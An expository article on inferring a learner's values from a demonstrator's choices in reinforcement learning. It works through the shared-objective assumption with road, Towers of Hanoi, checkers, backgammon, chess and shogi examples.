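# Inferring a learner's value function from a demonstrator's choices, and the assumption that both pursue the same objective

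## From a demonstrator's choice to a learner's values

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its behaviour by watching another agent, the demonstrator, that already performs the task. The demonstrator may be a person, an older control system or another program. Many methods simply copy what the demonstrator does. Others infer comparisons from its choices. When the demonstrator takes one of several options, the learner infers that this option is worth more than the others and adjusts its own value estimates until they agree with that comparison.

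Such comparisons are useful because people often choose well without being able to put a number on any option. But a choice reflects the demonstrator's aims, which the learner may not share. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, reviewed ways one agent can learn by watching another and remarked that inferring the learner's values from a demonstrator's choices "assumes congruity of objectives". Objectives are congruent if demonstrator and learner want the same thing, or at least rank the compared options the same way. A small problem that can be worked by hand shows where the assumption enters.

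### A junction with two roads

A delivery van at a junction can turn Left or Right. The junction is a *state*, a situation that requires a decision, and each turn is an *action*. Left earns 1 and leads to a market, where unloading earns 10 and ends the trip. Right earns 6 and ends the trip immediately. These numbers are *rewards*. The *reward function* R gives the reward an agent receives for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and it formally defines the agent's objective. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

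Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1; let it be 0.9 here. The *value function* V gives, for each state, the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward, so the market has a value of 10. The *action value* Q gives the same sum for taking a particular action first and acting well afterwards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the link between the two as a Bellman equation:

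Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

E is the average over the states the action may lead to. For the van, Left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and Right is worth 6, so the best policy is to turn Left and the junction has a value of 10. Engineers often write the same equation in terms of costs. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the best action is the one that minimises the immediate cost plus the "cost-to-go" of the next state.

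The van can choose correctly without knowing the numbers 10 and 6, as long as it knows which is larger. A demonstrator's choice might supply that fact.

### The inference and its premises

Suppose the demonstrator, in state s, takes action a when it could have taken b. Write Q_D for the demonstrator's action values and Q_L for the learner's. The inference then runs:

1. The demonstrator chose a over b, so Q_D(s, a) ≥ Q_D(s, b).
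2. Therefore Q_L(s, a) ≥ Q_L(s, b).

The last line is a *preference constraint*, an inequality that the learner imposes on its own values. A choice among five actions gives four constraints, one for each rejected action, but does not determine the order of the rejected actions.

In their account of a program from 1991, Price and Boutilier give three premises for the inference: the demonstrator is rational, meaning that it follows an optimal policy; it has the same reward function as the learner; and it chooses from the same set of actions. They conclude that the chosen action has a higher value than the alternatives for the demonstrator, and hence for the learner. The premises support only the slightly weaker conclusion that its value is at least as high, because an optimal agent may pick either of two equally good actions. A learner that enforces a strict inequality therefore adds information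 that the demonstration did not contain.

Only line 1 involves optimality, and it must be optimality over the whole future. A driver who compares only the next payment sees 1 on the left and 6 on the right and turns Right, so the learner infers the reverse of the correct constraint. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes in the same way between action preferences that concern the immediate reward and those that concern the expected long-term return. Only the long-term kind is easy to use, because the learner gets the best long-term outcome by taking the most preferred action in each state. However, the person who supplies these preferences must already know how things turn out.

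Many researchers weaken the premise by allowing the demonstrator to make errors, with errors that lose more value being less likely. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, which Skalse and colleagues analyse, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β measures the demonstrator's reliability. At the junction, the values of the two roads differ by 4, so the demonstrator turns Left about 98 per cent of the time with β = 1 and about 60 per cent with β = 0.1. A single observed turn is then evidence for the inequality in line 1 but does not prove it, so the learner needs to see many turns. Weakening the premise does not help to justify line 2, because more observations make the demonstrator's ranking more certain without showing whether it applies to the learner.

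The premise about actions is needed twice, in lines 1 and 2. Line 1 fails if the demonstrator had no choice. If roadworks had closed the right-hand road, the demonstrator's left turn would contain no information about Right. Line 2 fails if the learner cannot do what the demonstrator did. For example, a heavy lorry that follows a van down a narrow lane may not reach the market. For their purposes, Price and Boutilier need only a mild version of this condition: for each action the demonstrator takes, the learner must have one that leads to the same next states with the same probabilities. A preference constraint requires more, because it compares the action the demonstrator took with one it did not take. If the learner's version of Right leads somewhere better than the demonstrator's, the inequality can fail even though the learner can reproduce every move it saw.

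Only line 2 uses the assumption of a shared reward function, but without some such assumption, the learner's values cannot be inferred from the demonstrator's. One way to satisfy it is to have a teacher who knows the learner's objective choose on the learner's behalf, so that the choices deliberately express that objective. Price and Boutilier consider demonstrators that make no such effort and may not know that anyone is watching.

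In practice, the learner also has to know which action the demonstrator took. This can be hard to establish when outcomes depend partly on chance, because several actions may lead to the same next state. Price and Boutilier therefore think it more reasonable to assume that a learner can observe the states the demonstrator reaches than the actions it takes.

### How much agreement is enough

Suppose the demonstrator values Left at 10 and Right at 6, and turns Left while three different learners watch. Each learner adopts the constraint that Left is worth at least as much as Right.

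| Left is worth, to the learner | Right is worth, to the learner | Is the constraint true? | Cost of obeying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | yes | none |
| 5 | 1 | yes | none |
| 2 | 6 | no | 4 on every trip |

The learner with values of 10 and 6 has the same objective as the demonstrator, and the constraint guides it correctly. The learner with values of 5 and 1 has a different reward function, so one of the three premises is false, but the conclusion is still true. The learner with values of 2 and 6 turns Left, collects 2 and misses out on 6. Because all three learners watched the same behaviour, the third could not detect its mistake from the demonstration and would have to check its own rewards.

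Line 2 requires only that the two agents rank the compared options in the same order. Identical rewards are therefore sufficient, given the other premises, but not necessary.

How different may two reward functions be and still agree? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state the exact condition for the most demanding kind of agreement, in which two reward functions put every possible policy in the same order. They do so if and only if one can turn the first function into the second by some combination of three operations:

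- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Redistribution** moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing that action's average. An action that leads to either of two places with equal chance may pay 10 at both, or 20 at one and nothing at the other.
- **Potential-based shaping** adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state and zero to states where the task ends.

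Along any sequence of moves, the terms added by shaping cancel, except for the one at the start, so every action value in state s falls by Φ(s) and the gaps between actions stay the same. The learner with values of 5 and 1 is an example. If Φ is 5 at the junction and zero elsewhere, the payment on the left-hand road drops from 1 to −4 and the payment on the right-hand road drops from 6 to 1. The market still pays 10, and the two action values are 5 and 1.

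The inference does not require the demonstrator and learner to agree about every policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function is sufficient for computing an optimal policy if it has the same optimal policies as the true one. Sharing optimal policies is also enough here, because whatever an optimal demonstrator chooses is then optimal for the learner too, and no alternative can be worth more. A single constraint may hold even when the optimal policies differ. If there is a third road that is poor for the demonstrator but worth 8 to the learner that values Left at 5 and Right at 1, the demonstrator still turns Left. The learner then adopts one true constraint (Left over Right) and one false one (Left over the third road). If it obeys both, it loses 3 on each trip.

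The premise of a shared reward function also tacitly assumes a shared discount factor, since two agents with the same rewards can have different objectives if one is more patient than the other. If a learner has the demonstrator's rewards but a discount factor of 0.4 instead of 0.9, Left is worth 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 and Right is still worth 6, so the learner prefers Right while the demonstrator prefers Left. Skalse and Abate's result avoids this problem by holding the discount factor fixed, along with the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states.

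Price and Boutilier treat congruity as a matter of degree, so the closer the two objectives are, the more the learner can expect to gain from watching. In their own method, they avoid line 2 by having the learner take from the demonstrator only information about where actions lead and apply its own reward function to that information. Methods that infer rewards from behaviour start from line 1 and search for an objective that would make the demonstrator's choices optimal.

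### Ranking actions and ranking states

A program that plays a game or solves a puzzle often stores no action values at all. It scores states, looks at the state each action would produce, and moves to the one with the best score. For such a program it is tempting to read a choice of a over b as a ranking of the states to which a and b lead. The Bellman equation shows when this is legitimate. If both outcomes are certain, the preference amounts to

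R(s, a, s_a) + γV(s_a) ≥ R(s, b, s_b) + γV(s_b)

where s_a and s_b are the resulting states. If the two immediate rewards are equal they drop out, and V(s_a) ≥ V(s_b) remains, provided γ is above zero. If they differ, nothing follows about the states. Take an action that pays 5 now and leads to a state worth 0, and another that pays nothing now and leads to a state worth 4. Without discounting, a rational agent prefers 5 to 4 and moves into the *worse* state.

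The same problem arises in a worked example in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, although the book uses the example to teach something else. A traveller crosses a small grid to a goal, h, at the least total cost. From square e, the traveller can move directly to h at a cost of 8, or move to square f at a cost of 2 and then continue to h at a cost of 5. The route through f costs 7 in total, so the optimal traveller goes to f. A learner that took this choice as a preference for f over h would value an intermediate square above the goal.

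When outcomes are random, a rational agent can also end up in a worse state than the one it turned down. Suppose one action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and another leads for certain to a state worth 4, with no immediate rewards and no discounting. The first action has an expected value of 5, so a rational agent takes it, but half the time it ends up in the state worth 0. A learner can therefore infer from the choice which action has the higher expected value, but not how the individual states rank.

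Whether this matters depends on the problem. In Price and Boutilier's formulation, an agent's reward depends only on its state, not on its action. Two actions in the same state therefore have equal immediate rewards, and the ranking of actions can differ from the ranking of states only when outcomes are random. The same is true of puzzles in which every move has the same penalty. If a robot uses more fuel on one path than on another, the rankings can differ even without randomness.

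A ranking of states, when available, is more informative than a ranking of actions. Wirth and colleagues note that an action preference compares options within a single state, whereas state preferences relate different parts of the whole problem. But to act on state preferences, the learner must also know which action leads to which state.

### Copying the behaviour directly

A learner could skip values altogether, recording what the demonstrator did in each state and fitting a rule that reproduces it. This technique is known as *behavioural cloning*. Price and Boutilier describe early systems that fitted a decision tree to a human operator's perceptions and actions, with a time delay to match each action to the perception that had prompted it. The output is a policy, which at the junction consists of the instruction to turn Left.

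Cloning makes no claim about what anything is worth, so a cloned rule can describe the demonstrator accurately whatever the demonstrator wants. But anyone who wants the copy to serve the learner still needs the premises. Price and Boutilier accordingly hold that cloning, too, assumes a shared reward function, shared abilities and a full record of the demonstrator's actions. The learner for whom Left is worth 2 and Right 6 loses 4 per trip whether it copies the turn or adopts the constraint.

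The demonstrator's optimality matters in much the same way. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), most imitation methods aim to match the expert's performance, and a suboptimal expert can pass errors on to the learner, particularly in unusual situations. But in early cloning experiments, successful clones often outperformed the people they copied, which researchers called the "clean-up effect". Highly trained demonstrators who kept to a narrow optimal path also produced less reliable clones than demonstrators who made more mistakes and so passed through more of the states a learner might reach. Preference constraints have the same problem of limited coverage, since a demonstrator supplies them only for the states it visits.

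Preference constraints do not determine a unique value function either. At the junction, values of 10 for Left and 6 for Right satisfy the constraint, and so do 100 and −3. But the constraints shape value estimates that the learner can use to compare states it has not yet visited or to look several moves ahead, and that it can correct from its own experience. If Left turns out to be worth 2, the learner can lower its estimate for Left and may in time discover that Right is better. A cloned policy specifies turning Left but contains no value estimate to correct.

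## Utgoff and Clouse: expert moves as inequalities in the Towers of Hanoi

Price and Boutilier drew their three premises from a program by Utgoff and Clouse (1991) that fits its value estimates to a demonstrator's choices. In *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning*, Utgoff and Clouse wanted programs to learn an *evaluation function*, a formula that gives every state a score. A program that searches for a solution uses the scores to decide which state to examine next. It can learn them from what eventually happens after each state or from the moves an expert makes. Utgoff and Clouse saw no reason to choose between these sources. They built one program for each and a third that uses both.

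### Book moves in checkers

Learning from expert moves was already an old idea in game playing. Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, collected about 250,000 positions from master games on magnetic tape. Most of the games were draws, and when one side won, he used only the winner's moves. His program replayed the games and compared each move the master played, called the *book move*, with the other legal moves.

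In one version, the program scored a position as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares a player could move to. To set the weight of a feature, Samuel counted the rejected moves that scored lower on it than the book move and those that scored higher. The weight was

(lower − higher) / (lower + higher)

If 30 rejected moves score lower than the book move on a feature and 10 score higher, the feature's weight is 0.5. A feature on which the book move always scores highest gets a weight of 1, and a feature unrelated to the masters' choices gets a weight near 0. The program could study 300 to 600 moves a minute this way, compared with about one a minute in actual play.

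Samuel acknowledged that the procedure treats the book move as the only correct one, although another move might be just as good or the master might have blundered. He still expected the procedure to find the right weights if there were enough moves and the books were usually correct. A more elaborate scoring scheme, trained on about 174,000 book moves and tested without lookahead, rated the book move above every alternative in 38 per cent of 895 test cases. He had little reason to question whether the masters' objective matched the program's, since the rules of checkers determine who wins.

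Utgoff and Clouse look for a whole set of weights that reproduces the demonstrator's choices, whereas Samuel's formula sets each weight separately. Their method grew out of earlier work by Utgoff and Saxena (1987). *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) describes that earlier work as a way to use a known solution to build preference predicates, which test whether one state is better than another.

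### From a choice to a correction

Let F(x) be a list of numbers that describes state x, its *features*, and let W be a list of weights of the same length. The evaluation function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results:

H(x) = WᵀF(x)

Suppose a demonstrator can move to state B, C or D and moves to C. If high scores are good, the learner infers that H(C) > H(B) and H(C) > H(D). Written out, the first of these becomes

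Wᵀ(F(C) − F(B)) > 0

The learner knows both sets of features, so only W is unknown. Each further choice adds more such inequalities, and standard methods can search for weights that satisfy them. Utgoff and Clouse call this a *state-preference method*. Because the learner works with a single list of feature differences, a pair of states is no harder to learn from than one state. By contrast, *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (Tesauro, 1988) gives a neural network both alternatives as input.

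Utgoff and Clouse tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never places a larger disk on a smaller one, and tries to move the whole stack from one peg to another. Every move carries the same penalty and has a deterministic outcome, so a preference between moves is a preference between the states they lead to.

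A state's score in this puzzle estimates the number of moves still to make. Low scores are therefore good, and the inequality changes direction. If the demonstrator prefers x to y, the learner wants

Wᵀ(F(x) − F(y)) < 0

If the inequality already holds, the learner leaves W alone. Otherwise it writes D for the difference F(x) − F(y) and adds a multiple of D to the weights, choosing the multiple that makes the product exactly −1:

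c = (−1 − WᵀD) / DᵀD, and then W ← W + cD

For example, a state might be described by three yes-or-no features. The preferred state has the first but not the second, the rejected state has the second but not the first, and both have the same value for the third, so D = (1, −1, 0). The current weights are W = (0.5, 0, 0).

1. The product WᵀD is 0.5. It should be negative, so the learner has ranked the two states the wrong way round.
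2. DᵀD is 1 + 1 = 2, so c = (−1 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.75.
3. The new weights are (0.5, 0, 0) − 0.75 × (1, −1, 0) = (−0.25, 0.75, 0).

The product is now −0.25 − 0.75 = −1, as intended. The first feature lowers a state's estimated cost and the second raises it. The third weight stays at zero because the two states have the same value for the third feature, so the choice provides no evidence about it.

The target of −1 is a convenient choice, since any negative number would satisfy the inequality. The strict inequality causes no problem on the route Utgoff and Clouse used for training, because there is only one shortest way to move a full stack from one peg to another.

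### Three programs and one puzzle

The program S1 learns from preferences, T1 learns from its own experience, and I1 combines the two. All three use *best-first search*. They keep a list, the *frontier*, of positions they have reached but not yet examined. At each step they take the position with the lowest score, *expand* it by generating the positions one move away, and add those to the frontier.

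During training, a demonstrator picks the next position from the frontier, and S1 infers that it is better than every other position on the frontier. Some of those positions may be left over from earlier steps, so S1 gets more comparisons than it would from watching someone move the disks, since a player chooses only among positions one move away.

T1 has no demonstrator and uses *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which adjusts the value of a state toward the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. When T1 expands a position, it takes the lowest score among the positions one move away and adds 1 for the move. The *TD error* is the gap between this total and the position's current score, and T1 adjusts the weights to close a tenth of it. The solved puzzle has a score of 0 by definition, so repeated corrections spread information about the distance to the goal back along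 the route.

I1 makes both kinds of correction, as some neural-network methods did much later. It queries the demonstrator only if its last absolute TD error was larger than 0.9. Utgoff and Clouse intended the demonstrator to have a strong influence early and less as the scores improved.

They trained each program repeatedly on the same puzzle until it found the shortest solution or its weights began to cycle. A *trial* is one training run through the puzzle.

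| Program | Disks | Weight adjustments | Trials | Queries to the demonstrator | Expansions after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| S1 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 30 | 16 |
| S1 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 31 | 32 |
| T1 | 3 | 1,308 | 107 | 0 | 8 |
| T1 | 4 | 10,301 | 496 | 0 | 16 |
| T1 | 5 | weights cycled | – | 0 | 56 |
| I1 | 3 | 35 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| I1 | 4 | 131 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| I1 | 5 | 409 | 1 | 24 | 32 |

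The shortest solutions for three, four and five disks take 7, 15 and 31 moves and pass through 8, 16 and 32 positions, counting the start and the finish. S1 and I1 therefore learned to solve all three puzzles without expanding any position off the shortest route. T1 did so with three and four disks, but with five it expanded 56 positions when 32 would have been enough.

Preferences were clearly the stronger kind of information, but the adjustment counts exaggerate the difference. S1 made each correction in full and only when it had ranked two positions wrongly, whereas T1 made a tenth of each correction. The counts also leave out the brute-force search that S1's demonstrator used to find every best move.

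More fundamentally, T1 fails with five disks because it tries to learn the exact distance from every position to the goal, and no set of weights on these features can reproduce all those distances. Utgoff and Clouse acknowledge that no set of weights can put every position in the right order either, but to solve the puzzle, S1 only had to rank each position on the shortest route ahead of the others on the frontier.

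I1 needed far fewer adjustments than T1 but only modestly fewer queries than S1. S1 queried the demonstrator at every move, for totals of 7, 30 (two trials of 15) and 31 queries. I1 needed one trial per puzzle and queried the demonstrator on 6 of 7 moves, 14 of 15 and 24 of 31. With four disks, almost all of the saving came from needing one trial instead of two.

Each program trained and finished on the same puzzle, so the experiment does not show whether the learned scores would help from another starting position or with more disks.

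### An ordering without magnitudes

Like other preference constraints, S1's do not fix the magnitudes of its scores, so a score of 3 does not mean that the goal is three moves away. Utgoff and Clouse point out that if the preferences are transitive, infinitely many functions put every pair of positions in the right order, and any of them is perfect for making choices. S1's features include a constant that equals 1 in every position. The constant cancels whenever S1 subtracts one position's features from another's, so S1 never adjusts the constant's weight and cannot learn the overall level of the scores.

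More accurate estimates of states' values do not always lead to better choices. Weaver and Baxter give the example of two states worth 10 and 5. Estimates of 15 and 0 are each off by 5 but lead to the right choice, while estimates of 7 and 8 are each off by only 3 but lead to the wrong one.

TD learning can make this mistake even when it starts from the right order. Weaver and Baxter built a system with two states, worth 0.64 and 1.44, and a single weight that forced the first state's score to be twice the second's. TD learning started with a negative weight, which ranked the states correctly, and ended with scores of 1.76 and 0.88. These scores fit the true values as closely as the weight allowed but ranked the worse state first.

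Later research on planning supports the case for learning an order. Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, trained neural networks on inequalities much like those of S1, in which each position on an optimal solution must score better than everything else on the frontier. One of their tests was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. After training on puzzles with three boxes, a network that ranked positions solved 71 per cent of puzzles with six boxes, compared with 51 per cent for a network that estimated the remaining cost. Both used *greedy* search, which, like S1, considers only the estimated cost still to come. Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016), in *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics*, had already found that ranking outperformed ordinary regression on problems from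 planning competitions.

Ranking has the advantage of using the rejected positions. An example in *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) illustrates how a function can match the remaining cost at every step of a known solution and still give a low score to a position just off the route. Chrestien and colleagues also suspect that a correct order is easier to find, because stretching or squeezing the scores does no harm as long as their order stays the same.

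But magnitudes matter when a program adds its scores to something else. The search method A* ranks each position by the cost of the path so far plus the estimated cost of the rest. In experiments by Chrestien and colleagues, a network trained for greedy search solved 48 per cent of the largest mazes with greedy search, but only 37 per cent when A* used its scores. A network whose training inequalities included the cost so far solved 49 per cent with A*. Similarly, a learner that has its own rewards and knows only that the demonstrator prefers C to B cannot tell how much weight to give that preference against those rewards.

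### Where the shared goal enters

The demonstrator that trained S1 was a search procedure that looked for the best move toward Peg 3, which was also the learner's goal. Both therefore had the same objective by design, and the results cannot show how the method behaves when the objectives differ. The features also reflect this goal. Of the ten that Utgoff and Clouse list for the three-disk puzzle, four concern Peg 3 and two indicate whether a disk is "at its desired location".

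S1 corrects its weights without using a reward. Price and Boutilier note that methods like this one, which assume identical rewards, can work even if the learner has no reward function. But such a learner has nothing to check the demonstrator's preferences against.

I1 does have a check, because its TD corrections depend on the learner's own costs and goal. Utgoff and Clouse write that a learner can apply both kinds of training "without fear that they are incongruous", because both adjust the same function to help the learner identify the best state. This holds only if the best state for the demonstrator is also the best for the learner, since the same formula could also rank states for someone else's goal.

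Utgoff and Clouse name only one source of conflict, a demonstrator that makes mistakes, as a human might. They suggest that the learner can learn quickly from such a demonstrator and let TD corrections remove the flaws later. They had also begun to apply the combined approach to air traffic control, where the demonstrator and learner could have different goals because experts might disagree about how to weigh delay against other concerns.

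A thought experiment, which Utgoff and Clouse did not run, separates a difference in goals from a lack of skill. Suppose three disks start on Peg 1, and the demonstrator never makes a mistake but wants the stack on Peg 2, while the learner still wants it on Peg 3. The demonstrator starts by moving the smallest disk to Peg 2, because that is the fastest way to reach its goal. S1 infers that this position is better than the one with the smallest disk on Peg 3. For the learner it is worse, because the learner would need seven more moves with the disk on Peg 2 and six with it on Peg 3.

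Every later comparison is wrong in the same way. All the positions on the demonstrator's route, including the last, are seven moves from the learner's goal, while all the positions the demonstrator leaves on the frontier are six moves away. This demonstrator, though flawless, would give S1 a consistent set of constraints that are all false for S1.

The TD errors I1 computes from its own moves might not expose the problem quickly. Suppose its scores equal the exact number of moves to Peg 2. Each score on the demonstrator's route is then one higher than the next, as TD learning requires, so the TD error is zero until the stack is complete on Peg 2. That position has a score of 0, but the learner has not reached its own goal and must continue. The best neighbouring position has a score of 1, and adding 1 for the move gives 2. The TD error is therefore 2, which is above the threshold of 0.9,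 so I1 queries the demonstrator, whose choices again favour positions close to Peg 2.

Utgoff and Clouse noticed a milder form of this loop. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the TD error may rise for a while as the learner works on its own. The rise can trigger more queries to the demonstrator and prevent an improvement that would otherwise have followed. The problem is worse when the demonstrator has a different goal, because the demonstrator then gives the same wrong guidance at every query. A large TD error may mean that the learner still has much to learn, or that the demonstrator has taught it to pursue the wrong goal. I1 queries the demonstrator in both cases, although in the second it would do better to stop.

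## Tesauro: learning backgammon from an expert's preferred moves

The demonstrator in the Towers of Hanoi never made a mistake, but human experts do. Backgammon shows how their mistakes hurt a learner with almost exactly the same objective.

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions along a track. A player can send a lone enemy piece back to the start by hitting it, or build a blockade in front of it. The first player to take all their pieces off the board wins. A roll typically allows about 20 legal moves, and the dice make it hard to calculate far ahead, so good players rely mainly on judging positions.

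Tesauro and Sejnowski (1989), in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained a neural network to score one move at a time. Tesauro, a strong player, graded moves from −100 to +100 in about 3,200 positions. He could grade only a few moves in each, so the network trained on random scores, with a slight negative bias, for a sample of the rest. The network had no information about the alternatives to the move it was scoring. In one position, it gave 0.95 to a move that hit an enemy piece and 0.98 to a quieter move. The quieter move would normally have been correct, but it was wrong because a hit was available. Correcting this fault took about 20 specially designed examples.

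### Training on pairs of positions

Comparison training, which Tesauro introduced in 1988, requires the expert only to play. The network takes two positions as input, a and b, both reachable by a legal move. The expert chose one and rejected the other. The network learns to output 1 if the expert chose a and 0 if the expert chose b.

An ordinary network trained this way could contradict itself. It might change its answer when the two positions swap places, or prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Tesauro prevented this by building the network from two halves with identical weights. Each half reduces one position to a single number, f, and the two numbers enter the output with opposite signs:

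output = σ(f(a) − f(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If f(a) is 2 and f(b) is 1, the output is σ(1), or 0.73. Swapping the positions gives σ(−1), or 0.27, which is 1 − 0.73. Cycles are impossible because f assigns each position one number, and numbers have a consistent order.

After training, either half can score a position by itself, so a program can choose among 20 moves by scoring 20 positions. Tesauro expected these scores to help with the doubling cube, a device with which players raise the stakes. However, as with S1, the comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores. They therefore cannot establish whether a player is winning, which a player needs to know when deciding whether to double.

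The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann-rational model with two options, so one odd choice by the expert shifts the weights a little but doesn't make the problem unsolvable. If f is a weighted sum of features, training amounts to solving a softened version of Utgoff and Clouse's inequalities.

### Results against programs and against the teacher

Tesauro played both sides of 400 games and recorded his preferred moves as training data. He divided the positions in which the two sides could still hit or block each other into five categories, trained a network for each, and held back 200 positions per category for testing. The table gives the percentage of test positions in which each network picked his move.

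| Type of position | Scoring one move at a time | Comparison training |
|---|---|---|
| Player taking pieces off | 82 | 83 |
| Player bringing pieces home | 54 | 60 |
| Opponent taking pieces off | 56 | 54 |
| Opponent bringing pieces home | 60 | 66 |
| All others | 58 | 65 |

In the last category, which is the largest and hardest, the comparison network needed only about 300 weights, compared with 8,000 for the older network. The comparison network had no *hidden units*, the intermediate units that let a network combine features in more complicated ways. Adding them did not help, and Tesauro could not explain why.

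The combined system won 64 per cent of 2,000 games against Gammontool, a commercial program, compared with 59 per cent for the older networks. Against Tesauro himself it won 42 per cent of 400 games, up from an estimated 35 per cent. Tesauro (1989) then reported in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* that Neurogammon, another program trained on expert data, had won all five of its matches at that year's Computer Olympiad. No other entrant won more than three, according to Game AI Forum's *1st Computer Olympiad, Backgammon*.

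### Learning from who wins

Tesauro and Sejnowski had warned that a student trained only on a teacher's judgements cannot surpass the teacher, "except perhaps in thoroughness and endurance". A learner that uses the results of games has no such limit. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro trained networks that chose the moves for both sides and learned from the outcome. In the simplest version, the output estimates White's chance of winning. The only reward comes at the end of the game, when TD learning moves the last estimate toward 1 if White wins or 0 if Black does. The networks began with random weights and won about 1 per cent of games against Gammontool.

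For comparison, Tesauro trained networks with the same inputs on more than 15,000 positions from expert play. He also gave some self-taught networks the hand-designed features that Neurogammon used, such as the strength of a blockade.

| Source of training | Input | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's choices | board only | 59.4% |
| Self-play | board only | 66.2% |
| Expert's choices (Neurogammon) | board and features | 65% |
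| Self-play | board and features | 73% |

In 10,000 games between the best two board-only networks, the self-taught one won 55 per cent. It also matched Neurogammon despite having no hand-designed features.

The gap can't be attributed entirely to the expert's mistakes, because the best board-only network also trained on far more positions. It played 200,000 games against itself, which at 50 to 60 moves a game gives at least ten million positions, hundreds of times as many as the expert supplied.

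Tesauro also noticed that the expert-trained networks favoured blocking over racing, as human experts do, and so reached complicated positions that they could not evaluate properly. An expert's move may be best only for a player who can follow it up. Suppose a blocking move gives an expert a 70 per cent chance of winning but gives the learner only 40 per cent, because the learner will misplay the positions that follow. A running move gives either of them 60 per cent. The expert should then block and the learner should run, although both want to win and have the same legal moves. A preference constraint can therefore fail even when the objectives are identical and the demonstrator is flawless, if the learner cannot play the rest of the game as well as the demonstrator.

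### Mistakes that experts share

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a clearer case of expert error. For about 30 years, nearly all experts played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of securing a valuable point on the next turn. TD-Gammon, the program developed from the self-taught networks, rated a different move higher. When it played out the position after each move thousands of times with different dice, a test called a *rollout*, slotting did worse. A few leading players then won tournaments with the alternative, and slotting virtually disappeared from competition.

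A learner trained on the older games would have adopted a false constraint, and more games would only have strengthened it. The Boltzmann-rational model would not have prevented this, since it treats the more common choice as the better one. Rollouts exposed the mistake because the rules define what counts as winning. An observer who saw only the moves could not have told whether the experts had misjudged slotting or wanted something other than to win.

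TD-Gammon played much better than its expert-trained predecessors. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. With shallow lookahead, TD-Gammon eventually surpassed the best human players, according to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002).

Individual blunders do less damage to the learned function than shared beliefs, because different players blunder in different ways. In *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths*, Paulsen and Fürnkranz (2010) tried to build weak chess programs by fitting evaluation functions to the moves of weak players. They used four groups of players, rated from about 1000 (beginners) to 1600 (average club players). A 600-point gap should give the stronger player about 97 per cent of the points, but most of this difference in skill did not carry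 over to the trained functions. The function trained on the 1600 group scored only 63.5 per cent against the one trained on the 1000 group when both searched two moves ahead, counting each side's move separately, and 53 per cent when they searched four.

Some of the players' habits did affect the functions. In all four, a queen was worth little more than five pawns, instead of the usual nine. Paulsen and Fürnkranz's best guess is that weak players often blunder after winning a queen, so the advantage decides fewer of their games. If so, the low value may be accurate for those players but wrong for a program that uses a queen better.

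### Forty million weights from shogi records

At the time, self-play did not beat learning from expert records in every game. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver observed in 2000 that nobody had repeated its backgammon success in chess, Go or Othello. One likely reason is that the dice in backgammon force a self-taught program into varied positions. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, expert moves remained the better source of training data for years.

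Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, fitted a shogi evaluation function to recorded moves. Tesauro's backgammon network scored the position immediately after a move, which can mislead in shogi because a capture may look excellent until the opponent recaptures. Hoki and Kaneko instead compared scores obtained by *minimax search*, which looks ahead on the assumption that each side picks its best reply. For each recorded position they added up, over all the rejected moves,

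T(s(expert's move) − s(rejected move)), where T(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(ax))

Here s is the score from the search and a is a positive constant that sets how sharply T falls. Each term is near 0 if the expert's move scores much higher and near 1 if the rejected move does, so the total roughly counts the rejected moves that outrank the expert's. The program reduces it by repeating three steps:

1. Search a short way ahead after every legal move and note the final position that determines each score.
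2. Work out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the total.
3. Change each weight by one small fixed step in that direction.

Hoki and Kaneko required the values of the 13 piece types to add up to 6,500 because, once the weights rank the expert's moves first, scaling them all up keeps lowering the total loss.

They adjusted more than 40 million weights using about 4.5 million moves from 47,566 games, which gave 368 million pairs. The trained system picked the expert's move in only 37 per cent of test positions, but their program, Bonanza, played very strongly and won the 2013 World Computer Shogi Championship.

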